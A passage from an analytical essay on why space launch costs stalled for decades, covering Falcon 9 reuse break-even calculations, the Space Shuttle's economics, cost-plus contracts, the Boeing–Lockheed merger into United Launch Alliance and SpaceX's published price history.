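This made reuse look unattractive to people who expected the launch market to stay small. A discussion on NASA Watch, a website that follows the agency, mentioned articles arguing that reuse needed about 50 flights a year to pay for itself, and raised the question of whether there would be 50 payloads. According to Jones, the whole world had only 25 to 35 commercial launches a year before Falcon 9 expanded the market. The doubt was reasonable, because even in 2025 only 43 of the 165 Falcon 9 flights were for other customers. SpaceX got past 50 by launching its own Starlink satellites, which accounted for the other 122. In its *S-1/A*, the prospectus for its 2026 share offering, SpaceX explains that it started Starlink partly because it expected reuse to give it more launch capacity than traditional customers would need.

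### Three flights or ten

In August 2020 Musk wrote on Twitter that recovering the booster and fairing reduced Falcon 9's payload by less than 40%, and that recovery and refurbishment cost less than 10%, "so you're roughly even with 2 flights, definitely ahead with 3". United Launch Alliance had concluded that reuse pays only if each booster flies at least ten times. Since it launched fewer than ten times a year, it thought building a new rocket for every launch was cheaper.

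The formula shows which assumptions lead to each answer.

| Assumptions | Booster share b | Penalty p | Refurbishment f | Flights to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk's upper limits, counting only the booster | 1.00 | 40% | 0.10 | 2 |
| The worked example | 0.60 | 30% | 0.06 | 2.5 |
| Musk's upper limits, counting the whole rocket | 0.60 | 40% | 0.10 | 6 |
| Refurbishment at 40% of the cost of a new booster | 0.60 | 30% | 0.24 | 10 |

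By Musk's figures, reuse breaks even at exactly two flights if the booster is the operator's only expense, and at six if the new upper stage and launch operations are counted too. But he gave those figures as upper limits, and with a 30% payload penalty and cheap refurbishment, the break-even point falls back below three flights. His claim is therefore right for plausible values, but it doesn't follow from the numbers in his tweet.

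United Launch Alliance's answer was also plausible, at least at first. Jones reports that SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said refurbishing the first booster the company reflew, in 2017, had cost "substantially less than half" as much as building a new one. If that meant 40%, the break-even point for a full rocket would have been ten flights, and at 50% reuse would never have broken even.

The company's low flight rate strengthened its case. It could have been right about its own business and wrong about SpaceX's, because their factory costs K/L were so different. It also launched many military satellites to high orbits, where landing the booster reduces the payload by a larger share.

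The right measure of reuse is the average number of flights per booster across the fleet, because the operator pays for every booster it builds, including those that crash or fly only once. The Silicon Graybeard (2021), a blog, quotes an article accusing SpaceX's rivals of changing the standard by asking for a fleet-wide average of ten flights just as one booster was about to reach ten. By August 2020, SpaceX had built 11 boosters of the Block 5 type, the version designed for repeated flight, and flown them 37 times, an average of only about 3.4 flights each. Some customers, such as the military, still wanted new boosters, and Shotwell expected an average of only about ten over the life of the fleet.

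Crashes limit the average too. If each landing succeeds with probability s, and the operator plans to fly each booster N times, the expected number of flights is

(1 − s^N) / (1 − s)

Even with no planned limit on flights, the average number of flights per booster cannot exceed 1 / (1 − s), where s is the fraction of landings that succeed. Shubov (2021), in *Feasibility Study For Multiply Reusable Space Launch System*, counts 34 successful landings in 40 attempts up to July 2019, or 85%. At that rate a booster would fly fewer than seven times on average, however durable it was. For a fleet to average ten flights per booster, at least 90% of landings must succeed, so in 2019 United Launch Alliance had good reason to doubt that anyone would reach that average.

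### What Falcon 9's record settles

Since then, landings have become much more reliable. SpaceX reports that over 99% of its attempted booster recoveries in 2025 succeeded. It has qualified its fleet for 40 flights per booster. With a 99% success rate, a booster planned for 40 flights would make about 33 on average.

Space Daily's *Falcon 9 booster B1067 was originally built around a goal* (2026) gives the original target for Block 5 as at least ten flights without major refurbishment. Booster B1067 made its 37th flight on 25 August 2026, according to AIAA's *SpaceX Falcon 9 Booster Sets Reuse Record With 37th Flight* (2026). That was still the record for a single booster in October, when Mogg (2026) wrote about it in *SpaceX Just Proved Rocket Reuse Works Better Than Anyone Expected*.

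One booster's record is a poor guide to the average, but the prospectus has figures for the whole fleet. In 2025, only eight of SpaceX's 165 Falcon 9 launches used a new booster, which is about 20 launches for every new booster. In the first three months of 2026, the company launched 40 Falcon rockets and needed a new booster for just one. The ratio over its whole history is lower. By March 2026 it had made about 650 orbital launches, over 540 of them on reused boosters, or roughly six launches for each one on a new rocket. That total includes the early years, when SpaceX threw every booster away or was still learning to land them.

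Reuse now saves money even under the assumptions that give United Launch Alliance's break-even point of ten flights. If refurbishment costs 40% as much as a new booster, the payload penalty is 30% and each booster flies 20 times, c is 0.96. If refurbishment costs 10%, c is 0.70. SpaceX's saving on a full rocket is therefore between 4% and 30% if the other assumptions hold, depending mostly on the cost of refurbishment.

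The cost of refurbishing a booster is the least certain number in the calculation. In a May 2020 interview with Aviation Week, Musk put it at $250,000 per booster, less than 1% of the cost of a new one. He put the marginal cost of a reused Falcon 9 launch at $15 million, with $10 million going to the upper stage and the rest to the fairing, propellant, helium and recovery. These figures come from SpaceX, and nobody outside the company has been able to check them. The prospectus describes the work between flights only as "minimal refurbishment".

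Indirect evidence suggests that preparing a booster to fly again takes modest work. In 2020 technicians had to X-ray the tank welds for cracks and clean out the soot that kerosene fuel leaves in the Merlin engines' turbines. They replaced individual parts such as turbine wheels but almost never a whole engine. Only three of the booster's nine engines fire again for landing, which limits the wear. Preparing a booster then took about two months on average, and the fastest turnaround was 51 days. Booster B1067 later made its 34th flight 32 days after its 33rd, according to Behind the Black's *SpaceX launches first stage for record 34th time, passing shuttle Atlantis*. SpaceX flew 165 times in one year with at most a few dozen boosters, so it cannot be rebuilding them each time.

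SpaceX's accounts also show a saving. The company spreads the cost of boosters, fairings and Merlin engines over their lives as depreciation, but charges the full cost of each upper stage when it flies. SpaceX reports that more reuse lowered depreciation in its launch business by $80 million in 2024 and by a further $240 million in 2025. Starlink launches are recorded elsewhere in the accounts, so the 2025 saving is spread over about 43 customer launches, or about $5.6 million each. But depreciation depends on how many flights the company expects from a booster, so part of the drop may only reflect a longer expected life.

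We can't tell from the flight record or the accounts whether reuse would have saved United Launch Alliance money. Teslarati's *SpaceX competitor ULA CEO still questions the economic value of reusable rockets* reports that the company's chief executive, Tory Bruno, still doubted the economics after SpaceX had made booster landings routine. An operator with eight launches a year would still have the idle factory in the earlier example. However, SpaceX's success with 165 launches shows that such an operator's flight rate need not stay at eight.

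### The Space Shuttle

NASA planned the Shuttle around the same calculation. In 1971 and 1972 the economics consultancy Mathematica studied for NASA whether a reusable vehicle would repay its cost. It favoured the partly reusable design that NASA went on to build, the thrust-assisted orbiter shuttle. AEBrain's *The Space Shuttle* (2011), a blog post, quotes a later retrospective that put the break-even point for this design at around 25 flights a year. According to the post, the case also assumed that cheaper and safer liquid-fuelled boosters would replace the solid ones and that NASA would build a "space tug" to service satellites in much higher orbits, neither of which happened.

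NASA publicly promised more flights than the Shuttle needed to break even. In the early 1970s the agency talked of 48 flights a year at a marginal cost of about $15 million each, Pielke told Michigan Public (2011). The Shuttle flew 135 missions in thirty years. Through 2010 it averaged 4.43 flights a year, according to Smithsonian Magazine, less than a tenth of the promised rate and about a sixth of the break-even rate.

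The Shuttle failed to save money even though its orbiters were reused many times. NASA built five orbiters that went to space, and they flew 27 times each on average, even though accidents destroyed two of them. Discovery flew 39 times, two more than the Falcon 9 booster B1067 had flown by October 2026. An orbiter also did much more than a booster on each trip, since it carried a crew, reached orbital speed and had to survive re-entry.

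The Shuttle's marginal cost also came out close to what NASA had promised. Mises Daily put NASA's early estimate at $7 million per launch, a news article reposted by Nonsense Verse (2011) put it at $10.4 million, and Pielke recalled $15 million. Assuming these are 1972 dollars, the price index in Pielke's table converts them to $30 million, $44 million and $64 million in 2010 dollars. NASA's 1993 estimate of the marginal cost was $63 million, also in 2010 dollars. NASA defined marginal cost narrowly, which makes the match look better than it was, but one more flight did not cost far more than planned.

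The fixed costs and the flight rate failed together. In NASA's 1993 estimates, the average operating cost per flight exceeded the marginal cost by $369 million, which was each flight's share of the fixed costs. The Shuttle flew seven times that year, so the fixed costs came to roughly $2.6 billion. Adding the marginal cost, the operating cost per flight at L flights a year would have been about

$44 million + $2,600 million / L

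At 25 flights a year this gives about $148 million, and at the promised 48 about $98 million, which is less than a quarter of the actual average. The formula assumes that the same staff and vehicles could have handled the extra flights, which is almost certainly false.

With four orbiters in service, 48 flights a year would have meant launching each one every month. But each orbiter needed months of inspection and refurbishment between missions, as Gaetani and Whalley describe. Discovery averaged about 1.4 flights a year over its 27-year career, while B1067 has averaged about seven. SpaceX now achieves about the monthly turnaround that NASA's plan required, but with a booster that never reaches orbit.

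Refurbishing an orbiter took so many people that it was in effect a fixed cost. Jones quotes an estimate that launch, mission and crew operations staff made up a third of the Shuttle's operating costs. About another quarter went on NASA's centres, programme support, maintaining capability and improving the vehicle. Physics Today's *Cheap access to space still a distant dream* (2011) puts the number of people who serviced and maintained the Shuttles at 35,000. At 4.43 flights a year, that is nearly 8,000 person-years per flight. The formula treats refurbishment as a cost of each flight, but NASA paid for it all year.

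The payload penalty was also severe. Each extra kilogram of landing gear on the orbiter displaced a full kilogram of cargo, whereas a kilogram added to a booster displaces much less. Shubov puts the orbiter's weight at 78 tonnes and its maximum payload at 27.5 tonnes, so the vehicle made up about three-quarters of the mass that reached orbit. The true penalty is smaller, because an expendable upper stage would also have weighed something. But even with a 60% penalty, a reusable vehicle saves money per kilogram only if each flight costs less than 40% as much as a flight of the expendable rocket.

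Some of the Space Shuttle's problems with reuse came from decisions in the early 1970s. Roger Launius, a historian at the National Air and Space Museum, told Nonsense Verse that budget cuts and compromises, such as enlarging the payload to hold military satellites, limited the promise of cheap and frequent flights. Physics Today also cites the technology of the time, the size of the vehicle and compromises that made it more complex. A larger, more complicated orbiter raised both the refurbishment cost and the payload penalty, and slower refurbishment lowered the flight rate.

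NASA might have flown more often with a simpler orbiter, but there probably wasn't enough cargo. From 2000 to 2009, the Delta rocket averaged 7.2 launches a year and the Atlas 4.4, counting government and commercial customers, according to Smithsonian Magazine. If the Shuttle had taken all of those launches on top of its own average, it would have flown about 16 times a year, well short of 25.

Once the Shuttle was flying, its costs were easier to predict. Around 1990, Pielke and Byerly used its first eight years of operation to forecast the next twenty. They expected about eight flights a year at about $800 million each, in 2010 dollars. NASA spent $4.7 billion a year rather than the $6.2 billion they forecast, but the Shuttle flew only 4.7 times a year, so each flight cost about $1 billion. Including development, the lifetime average was $1.5 billion per flight.

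## Why government buying and thin demand kept launch expensive

Throwaway rockets stayed expensive too, so the Shuttle's troubles cannot fully explain the stall. Jones thinks the fundamental cause was a lack of competition. United Launch Alliance had a monopoly, and its government customers needed reliability and had little incentive to press for lower costs. He also blames the rockets' military heritage and a culture of building them by hand.

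But the monopoly cannot explain most of the stall, because the merger that created it came in 2006, about 35 years after costs stopped falling. Some explanations for the earlier decades fit the evidence much better than others.

### Whether technology set a floor

Because rockets carry so little payload for their weight, launch may have stayed expensive until engines, materials and electronics improved. *Reusable space launchers*, an Assemblée nationale briefing for French legislators, explains Europe's position in these terms. Europe had no powerful reusable engine with adjustable thrust and had not mastered bringing a stage back, which American engineers had worked on for a decade.

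But most of the known ways to cut costs needed no new technology. Jones cites a 1996 engineering text that proposed simpler vehicles with fewer parts, wider safety margins, industrial production methods and higher launch rates. He also cites an estimate that such changes could have cut the Saturn V's cost per kilogram, already the lowest in the West, by a factor of five.

Prices also moved without any new technology. In April 2017 United Launch Alliance's chief executive said that the company had cut the price of its Atlas V rocket by about a third because of competition from SpaceX and others, according to Fortune's *Rocket Launch Prices Are Crashing Amid Competition From SpaceX* (2017). The Atlas V had been flying since 2002. Some of the cut may have come out of profit, but the price could not have fallen that far if it had already been as low as the technology allowed.

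### Three attempts at a single-stage vehicle

The strongest evidence for a technical limit is that the American government paid for several attempts to do better, and the hardware failed.

The National Aero-Space Plane was a joint programme of the Defense Department and NASA, formally established in 1985. It aimed to build the X-30, a crewed craft that would take off and land on a runway and reach orbit without dropping any stages. For most of the climb its engines would burn oxygen from the air, to save the weight of carrying it. GAO's *National Aerospace Plane* (1992) found that the projected cost had risen from $3.1 billion in 1986 to as much as $17 billion. Tests indicated that the engine produced too little thrust at lower speeds, and the X-30 had become so heavy that it might not reach orbit. Potential users had made this worse by asking for the features of a working vehicle in an experimental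 one. GAO's *National Aero-Space Plane* (1993) suggested that Congress consider restricting the programme's funding until its future was clearer. The government ended the programme without building the X-30.

The DC-X, or Delta Clipper Experimental, was a much more modest project, a small test rocket that McDonnell Douglas built for the Defense Department. In 1993 it began taking off, hovering and landing upright on its engines. It never went near orbit, but it showed that a small ground crew could fly a rocket, land it and fly it again. In July 1996 a landing leg failed to extend, and the vehicle tipped over and burned. NASA had just chosen a different design for its next test vehicle and did not build a replacement.

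That next vehicle was the X-33, an uncrewed craft that Lockheed Martin agreed in 1996 to develop. It was meant to fly at up to 13 times the speed of sound, without reaching orbit, to test the technology for a full-size single-stage launcher called VentureStar. NASA hoped to cut the cost of launch from $10,000 per pound on the Shuttle to $1,000. GAO told Congress in 2001 that problems with the fuel tanks, engines, heat shield and avionics had delayed the planned first flight from March 1999 to October 2003. In November 1999 a tank made of composite material, which is lighter than metal, failed in a test. Some NASA and Lockheed staff had raised concerns about its design, but the agreement did not require Lockheed to respond to them.

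Lockheed offered another $95 million for an aluminium tank and asked NASA for about $200 million to finish the vehicle. NASA did not have the money in reserve, and in 2001 it stopped funding the X-33. By then NASA had spent $912 million and Lockheed $357 million, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA kills X-33 and X-34*. A Lockheed spokesman said the business case did not support continuing without government help. GAO noted that forecasts of the commercial launch market had shrunk, which gave the companies less reason to keep investing.

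Technology did limit these vehicles, partly because their sponsors chose a single-stage design, which leaves almost no margin for extra weight. In March 2001 NASA officials told reporters that a reusable launcher would need more than one stage, according to SpaceNews. None of the three programmes tried to build a cheap two-stage rocket, so their failure is weak evidence that one could not have been built.

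### Cost-plus contracts

Under a cost-plus contract, a supplier that finds a cheaper way to build an engine receives less money, and the buyer expects a lower cost next time. The best-known evidence that this raised costs is a NASA comparison that Jones describes. In 2010 the agency used its standard cost model to estimate that developing Falcon 9 under traditional contracts would have cost $1,383 million. It estimated SpaceX's actual cost at $443 million, or 68% less. That gap cannot all be due to the contract, since SpaceX also had a smaller workforce, fewer layers of management and more in-house production.

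The main objection is that the government did try fixed prices during the stall. NASA fixed its contribution to the X-33 at $912.4 million, and Lockheed and its partners agreed to pay for any overruns. But when the overruns grew, they could withdraw without penalty. They were also risking less of their own money than it seemed because, as GAO noted in 1999, contractors could recover research spending by adding it as overhead to the price of other government work. Counting this and NASA's own staff, GAO put the government's share at $1.23 billion and industry's at $125 million, or about 9% of the total.

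Military launches had a similar history. Su and colleagues report that the government bought launches from Boeing and Lockheed Martin at fixed prices between 2002 and 2005, but gave both companies extra $500 million contracts for development and infrastructure after commercial demand collapsed. From 2006 it paid for launch infrastructure under separate cost-plus contracts.

A fixed price gives a supplier a reason to save money only if the buyer can let it lose money. The Pentagon needed both companies' rockets to keep flying, so it was going to cover their fixed costs whatever the contract type. Cost-plus contracts probably made the stall worse, but they were used partly because there were few suppliers and few launches.

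### Few launches

American agencies bought 267 launches between 2002 and 2023, or about 12 a year, by Su and colleagues' count. Except for a short period in the late 1990s, military and civilian government launches made up most of the market until Starlink. The commercial part was small and hard to enlarge. Jones notes that communications satellites use a limited number of internationally allocated positions in geosynchronous orbit. Satellite Observation's *CNES director of launchers talks reusable rockets* (2018) reports that the launcher director of CNES, the French space agency, said only about 25 satellites a year were open to global commercial competition.

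With so few launches, each one had to cover a large share of the fixed costs, and cutting the price did not bring in much new business. A supplier that halves its price has to sell more than twice as many launches to raise its revenue. Satellite owners had little reason to buy that many, because launch was often a small part of their total cost. If a satellite costs $500 million and its launch costs $65 million, halving the launch price reduces the total by less than 6%.

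Patents provide some support for this explanation. Gaetani and Whalley found that the largest surge in American space patents came in the 1990s, before SpaceX existed, and that established aerospace firms accounted for most of it. The surge was mainly in satellites, software and communications rather than rockets, and it coincided with government decisions that gave private satellite operators radio spectrum and licences. The established firms could evidently invent when there was a market. Patents are a rough measure, because a cheaper way to run a factory or a launch pad may never be patented. Gaetani and Whalley also do not claim that the policies caused the surge.

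It is hard to tell how much of the thin demand resulted from high prices. Some customers, such as operators of large satellite constellations, could have existed only if launch had been cheaper. But a company would have had to build a cheaper rocket before finding out whether those customers would appear.

### Payloads worth more than their launch

Government satellites are so valuable that a cheap but unproven rocket can be a bad deal. Suppose a proven rocket costs P₁ and fails with probability q₁, while a newcomer costs P₂ and fails with probability q₂. If the satellite is worth S, a buyer who cares only about expected cost should choose the newcomer when

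P₁ − P₂ > (q₂ − q₁) × S

Su and colleagues quote an Air Force official who put the earlier GPS III navigation satellites at about $500 million each and a Falcon 9 launch at about $65 million. Each extra percentage point of failure risk therefore adds $5 million in expected satellite losses. A new launch provider that fails ten percentage points more often than an established one would have to charge $50 million less to make up for it. For a $1 billion satellite, the discount would have to be $100 million, which is more than the $96.5 million the Air Force paid SpaceX in 2017 to launch one GPS satellite.

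The formula leaves out delay, which can be the larger loss. A typical government satellite took about $1 billion and five years of work, according to a staff letter from the Federal Trade Commission, which reviews American mergers. Spares were too expensive to build, so the government bought larger launches only from firms with an established record (Moiseyev, 2006, *Proposed Joint Venture Between The Boeing Company and Lockheed Martin Corporation*). The government also bore the loss itself, because NASA may not buy insurance and American law requires the launch company and the satellite's owner to waive claims against each other.

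These rules made entry very difficult, because a new company needed a launch record to win payloads and needed payloads to build one. But the need for reliability doesn't explain why the proven rockets were so expensive. Su and colleagues note that Europe's Ariane 5 and Russia's Soyuz-2 were about as reliable as United Launch Alliance's rockets, and several Soviet designs in Jones's table were much cheaper per kilogram than Western ones.

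### Private companies that never reached orbit

Three private companies tried to sell cheaper launches before SpaceX, and none got as far as a failed orbital launch.

Lutz Kayser founded OTRAG in West Germany in the 1970s to build rockets from bundles of cheap, identical tubes. The company began test flights in Zaire in 1977. Other governments, including the Soviet Union, objected, partly because the same technology could be used for missiles. Zaire ended the arrangement in 1979. OTRAG moved its tests to Libya, which increased their suspicion, and the company eventually shut down.

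Andrew Beal, a Texas banker, founded Beal Aerospace in 1997 and paid for it himself. The company test-fired a very large engine in 2000 and closed later that year. Beal blamed NASA's plans to fund other companies' launchers, saying an unsubsidised company could not compete with them. He had reasons to prefer this explanation, and the company still had most of its rocket to build. But NASA did award contracts to 22 companies for its new launcher programme in 2001.

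Kistler Aerospace, founded in 1993, designed a two-stage rocket with both stages reusable. It was counting on launching the large constellations of communications satellites that several firms were planning. Iridium, the first of these firms to launch one, went bankrupt in 1999. Kistler ran out of investors and filed for bankruptcy in 2003 with its rocket unfinished. In 2006 NASA chose Kistler's successor, Rocketplane Kistler, alongside SpaceX to develop cargo services for the Space Station. NASA ended the agreement a year later because the company could not raise its share of the money.

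Kistler is the clearest case of thin demand stopping an entrant, because its plan depended on customers who disappeared. OTRAG failed mainly for political reasons, and Beal failed because its owner decided not to compete with the government's favourites.

### Jobs and the factory

Another explanation is that governments paid for launch partly to create jobs. Jones describes United Launch Alliance as an integrator with hundreds of subcontractors, whose dozens of facilities were spread across the country. He calls this a political necessity for a government-funded jobs programme. Subcontracting adds cost because every subcontractor charges its own overhead and profit. SpaceX estimated that work it did in-house for one dollar would cost three to five dollars if subcontracted, though this is a company's estimate of its own advantage. Jones also quotes an Air Force study arguing that NASA had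 no incentive to cut the Shuttle's labour costs, because its political support depended on jobs in congressional districts.

Alain Charmeau, then head of ArianeGroup, the main contractor for Europe's Ariane rockets, described the problem in a 2018 interview with the German magazine Der Spiegel. If Europe had ten guaranteed launches a year and a rocket that could fly ten times, he said, ArianeGroup would build one rocket a year. "I cannot tell my teams: 'Goodbye, see you next year!'" The quotation comes from Berger (2018), *Ariane chief seems frustrated with SpaceX for driving down launch costs*, which relied on an English translation.

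Berger took the remark as an admission that reuse would be too efficient for a company that exists to provide jobs. But Charmeau also said that reuse would need about 30 launches a year to repay the investment. An idle factory would be a problem even for a company that cared only about money, though Charmeau exaggerated how idle it would be, because ArianeGroup would still have to build upper stages if it reused only the booster. His remark is good evidence that low demand discouraged reuse, and weaker evidence that protecting jobs did.

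United Launch Alliance's history also counts against the jobs explanation. After the merger, it moved production of both its rockets to a single plant in Decatur, Alabama. Politics made this consolidation slower and more expensive but didn't prevent it.

### Home-built rockets

Governments mostly refused to buy foreign launches, even cheap ones. Su and colleagues found that only 7.5% of government launches between 1985 and 2024 used a foreign rocket. About two-fifths of those were Russian missions on Ukrainian rockets inherited from the Soviet Union, and without them the share was about 4%. The Chinese government never used a foreign rocket. According to the FTC letter, law and national security required the American government to buy its larger launches at home. Cheap Soviet rockets therefore put no pressure on the price of American military launches.

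Europe protected its rockets for similar reasons. *Where is the European satellite-launching industry headed?* (Charmeau, 2019) described independent access to space as a strategic, political and industrial issue as well as an economic one. In the Spiegel interview, Charmeau complained that high prices for American government launches subsidised SpaceX's commercial ones, and said the new Ariane 6 would need five launches in 2021 and eight guaranteed ones in 2022. *Arianespace complains over SpaceX "low prices"* (Forrester, 2018) reported that ArianeGroup was aiming for about $82 million for the smaller Ariane 6, compared with $62 million to $65 million for Falcon 9.

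Protecting domestic launch companies was expensive for the countries that insisted on it. A companion paper to Terzi and Nicoli's, summarised by the space journalist Leonard David, found that European launch now costs more than three times as much as American launch. But protection cannot explain why American companies did not undercut each other, or why American launch prices later fell while the rule to buy at home remained. Protection made the stall worse by leaving each government with one or two suppliers, but it did not harm new domestic suppliers.

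### Two rockets become one company

In 1994 the Air Force started the Evolved Expendable Launch Vehicle (EELV) programme to develop cheaper, more reliable throwaway rockets from older technology. Lockheed Martin built the Atlas V and Boeing the Delta IV, and both began operating in 2002. The programme was a partial success, since both rockets proved reliable and were cheaper per kilogram than the older Titan IV.

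The companies had also expected commercial customers, most of whom vanished when the dotcom bubble burst. The military could not choose just one rocket, because American policy required two separate families in case a failure grounded one of them. According to the FTC letter, the Pentagon planned to divide launches between the two companies without competition, under a scheme called Buy 3. It would use cost-plus contracts and pay the companies nearly $550 million a year for infrastructure.

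Boeing and Lockheed Martin proposed to combine their launch businesses as United Launch Alliance, and said this could save about $150 million a year. The FTC's staff objected that the venture "unambiguously will create a monopoly". They expected higher prices and less innovation, doubted that the companies would pass on the savings, and thought a newcomer such as SpaceX would take too long to make a difference. SpaceX also opposed the venture in its *Comments of Space Exploration Technologies Corp* (2006).

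The Pentagon accepted that the Boeing/Lockheed merger might raise prices but believed that having one team launch both rockets would be more reliable, according to FlightGlobal's *DoD gives go-ahead to Boeing/Lockheed joint venture*. The FTC (2006) announced that its commissioners had voted 5–0 to allow the merger, with conditions such as protecting competitors' confidential information. In *Statement of Commissioner William E. Kovacic*, Kovacic (2007) wrote that regulators should weigh national security through the usual questions about price, quality and innovation. He later explained that the approval had assumed significant gains from the merger and the best efforts of the Pentagon and NASA to help new companies enter.

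In Su and colleagues' data, the average price of an American government launch rose from about $8,200 per kilogram of capacity before the merger to $11,000 afterwards, in 2010 dollars.

### A model of the launch market

Su and colleagues tried to work out whether the merger was still a good decision. They first measured how much more reliable rockets become when they are launched more often, using 1,934 government launches from 1985 to 2024 by the United States, the Soviet Union and Russia, China, Japan, India and EU members. They left out each rocket's first year of flights. The launches succeeded 96.3% of the time.

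Su and colleagues measured experience by the number of times a rocket family had flown in the previous two years. Comparing launches within the same family, they found that doubling this number raised the chance of success by about 1.3 percentage points, which removes roughly a third of failures. For United Launch Alliance's 122 Atlas V and Delta IV launches, the estimate predicts 3.7 failures, or 2.6 with twice the experience. The result could be misleading if governments gave the hardest missions to rockets with little experience, but the estimate hardly changed when Su and colleagues also modelled the choice of rocket.

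They then built a model of the American market in which the government has 20 chances a year to buy a launch. Each time, the companies bid, and the government picks a rocket or decides not to launch. A rocket's cost is

c = A × k^(−0.234) × z

where A is a constant for each type of rocket, k is the know-how gained from launches, and z is luck. Doubling k cuts the cost by 15%. Without new launches, about half of a rocket's know-how disappears each year. The government's benefit from a launch is

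u = a + 1.55 × ln(k) − 0.63 × p + ε

where p is the price in thousands of dollars per kilogram, a depends on the rocket and the period, and ε is chance. From this it follows that the government would pay about $25 million more for a 15-tonne launch if the rocket's know-how doubled. The extra 1.3 points of reliability would save only $13 million even on a $1 billion satellite, so the government may have been paying to avoid delay as well, or the estimate may have picked up other advantages of established rockets.

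The model also indicates that the government responded to price. When both rockets are experienced and made by rival companies, a 10% cut in both prices raises the number of launches by about 16% in the short run. But the companies would have to build 16% more rockets for only about 4% more revenue, so they had little to gain from cutting prices.

The table gives the simulated results for different market structures, with prices in 2010 dollars.

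| Market structure | Price per kilogram in 2016 | Government launches in 2016 | Long-run value to the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two companies, merged after 2006 | $10,630 | 8.6 | $8.7 billion |
| Two companies throughout | $10,110 | 3.8 | $6.2 billion |
| One company, but no shared learning | $10,170 | 2.9 | $6.1 billion |
| Atlas V only | $10,180 | 2.7 | $5.9 billion |
| State control, launches at cost | n/a | 16.8 | $19.2 billion |

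Without the merger, prices would have been about 5% lower, but the government would have bought fewer than half as many launches, on less reliable rockets. The merger does better because the model assumes that once one company owns both rockets, each launch of one also adds to the know-how for the other. A monopolist also keeps the future benefits of learning, so it is willing to lose money early on. When both rockets are new and cost about $16,600 per kilogram, a monopolist charges $12,800 and rival companies charge $14,700.

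The result depends on the assumption of shared learning. Without it, the government does slightly worse with a monopoly than with two companies, and the model predicts 32% fewer launches in the monopoly years. Su and colleagues have some evidence for shared learning, including the move to a single factory. They also assume a 15% learning rate, based on NASA's figures for aerospace. When they assumed no learning in costs, the results changed in size but not in direction.

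I would trust the verdict on the merger less than the table suggests, for two reasons.

Actual prices then rose by about a third, but simulated prices rose by only 8%, so the model may understate how much a monopoly can charge. It also assumes no new rockets before 2017, so it leaves out the harm to innovation that the FTC's staff had feared.

The model also suggests that the government bargained badly with the monopolist. A buyer is willing to pay more for a launch if it considers how buying now will improve later rockets, and a monopolist can raise its price to match. If the government had committed to judging each launch only on its immediate value, the monopolist would have cut its average price by 12%, from $10,600 to $9,300 per kilogram. With two rival companies, the same policy would have backfired, because the government would have bought almost no launches and neither company would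 have gained experience.

State control does best in the table because the government pays only the cost of each launch and buys about twice as many. This assumes a state-run operation is as efficient as a private one. Su and colleagues calculated that the advantage over the monopoly disappears if state control raises production costs by about 38%. With costs 50% higher, the government would launch almost nothing. Their extreme example of inefficiency is the Shuttle, at almost four times the price of an Atlas V launch with comparable lift. The 38% figure applies only when nobody can introduce a new rocket; otherwise, state control remains better at much higher levels of inefficiency.

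In the model, United Launch Alliance can replace its two old rockets with a cheaper one from 2017 on, as it later did with the Vulcan. The chance that it does so in a given year is about 15% when it competes with SpaceX and 7% when it has no rival. The chance is lower without a rival because the old rockets are still profitable, so replacing them raises the company's long-run value by only about $5 billion, from $16 billion to $21 billion. With SpaceX in the market, the old rockets are worth almost nothing and the gain is about $15.5 billion. The absolute probabilities are rough, because Su and colleagues assume that a new rocket costs $16.5 billion on average, a figure that includes NASA's $40 billion Space Launch System, while the Vulcan reportedly cost about $6 billion.

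This is probably the best account of why the established companies did not end the stall themselves. They had a small market, customers who would not risk an unproven rocket, and old products that still made money. In the model, SpaceX's arrival is a surprise from outside, so the model can be used to estimate how an established company reacts to a cheaper rival, but it doesn't explain why that rival took so long to appear.

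## How SpaceX lowered the price before it reused a booster

The cheaper rival was Falcon 9, which SpaceX sold at a low price for years before it could reuse any part of the rocket. Falcon 9 first flew in June 2010. SpaceX first landed a booster in December 2015, on the rocket's 20th flight, and first reused one in March 2017.

The low price was already changing the market by then. The FAA, which licenses American launches, reported in its *2017 Commercial Space Transportation Compendium* that US companies had been taking commercial launches from Russia since 2014, partly because SpaceX had entered the market. In 2014, a Falcon 9 launch for a communications satellite cost nearly $15 million less than one on China's Long March 3B, and the Chinese seller decided not to match the price. That October, United Launch Alliance announced that it would try to halve its launch costs.

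Elvis, an astronomer, wrote in *The Crisis in Astrophysics and Planetary Science* (2016) that reaching low Earth orbit had cost about $10,000 per kilogram for decades, and that SpaceX advertised a rate of about $3,000. He expected reuse to halve that rate. Two years later, Jones wrote that reuse had "not so far actually cut cost".

### The price list, version by version

SpaceX has published its prices since before Falcon 9 existed, and the quoted price of a Falcon 9 flight rose between 2005 and 2012. When SpaceX announced the rocket in September 2005, it quoted $27 million per flight with a narrow fairing and $35 million with a wide one, according to SpaceNews. On the day of the first flight, the price was $45.8 million to $51.5 million (The Register, 2010). A SpaceX brochure archived in March 2012 lists $54 million to $59.5 million for flights in 2013.

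The table shows each price list alongside the capacity to low Earth orbit that SpaceX advertised. The last column is in 2018 dollars, adjusted using US consumer prices, to match Jones's figures for older rockets.

| Price list | Price | Advertised capacity | Cost per kilogram, money of the day | Cost per kilogram, 2018 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005, planned rocket | $35 million | 9,500 kg | $3,700 | $4,700 |
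| 2010, first version | $45.8–51.5 million | 10,450 kg | $4,400–4,900 | $5,000–5,700 |
| Early 2012 | $54–59.5 million | 10,450 kg | $5,200–5,700 | $5,700–6,200 |
| July 2013, longer rocket | $54 million | 13,150 kg | $4,100 | $4,500 |
| 2015, same rocket | $61.2 million | 13,150 kg | $4,700 | $4,900 |
| 2016, more powerful version | $62 million | 22,800 kg | $2,700 | $2,800 |

The capacity in the 2010 row comes from the later brochure and was optimistic. The version that flew until 2013 could lift only about 9,000 kg, so a full load cost about $5,900 to $6,600 per kilogram.

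Musk (2011) predicted in *Statement on Launch Costs from SpaceX CEO Elon Musk* that "our prices will decline over time", but the list price never fell, and until 2016 it rose slightly faster than inflation. The cost per kilogram fell because the rocket carried more.

Most of that gain seems to come in 2016, but part of the jump reflects a change in what SpaceX advertised. Behind the Black's *SpaceX updates its prices* reported that advertised capacity had risen 73%, from 29,000 pounds to over 50,000 (22,800 kg), while the price hardly moved. SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, had said that the 2013 rocket could carry about 30% more than the price list showed, or about 17,100 kg, because the company was holding back fuel for landing experiments. The 2016 figure is for a rocket that keeps no fuel for landing.

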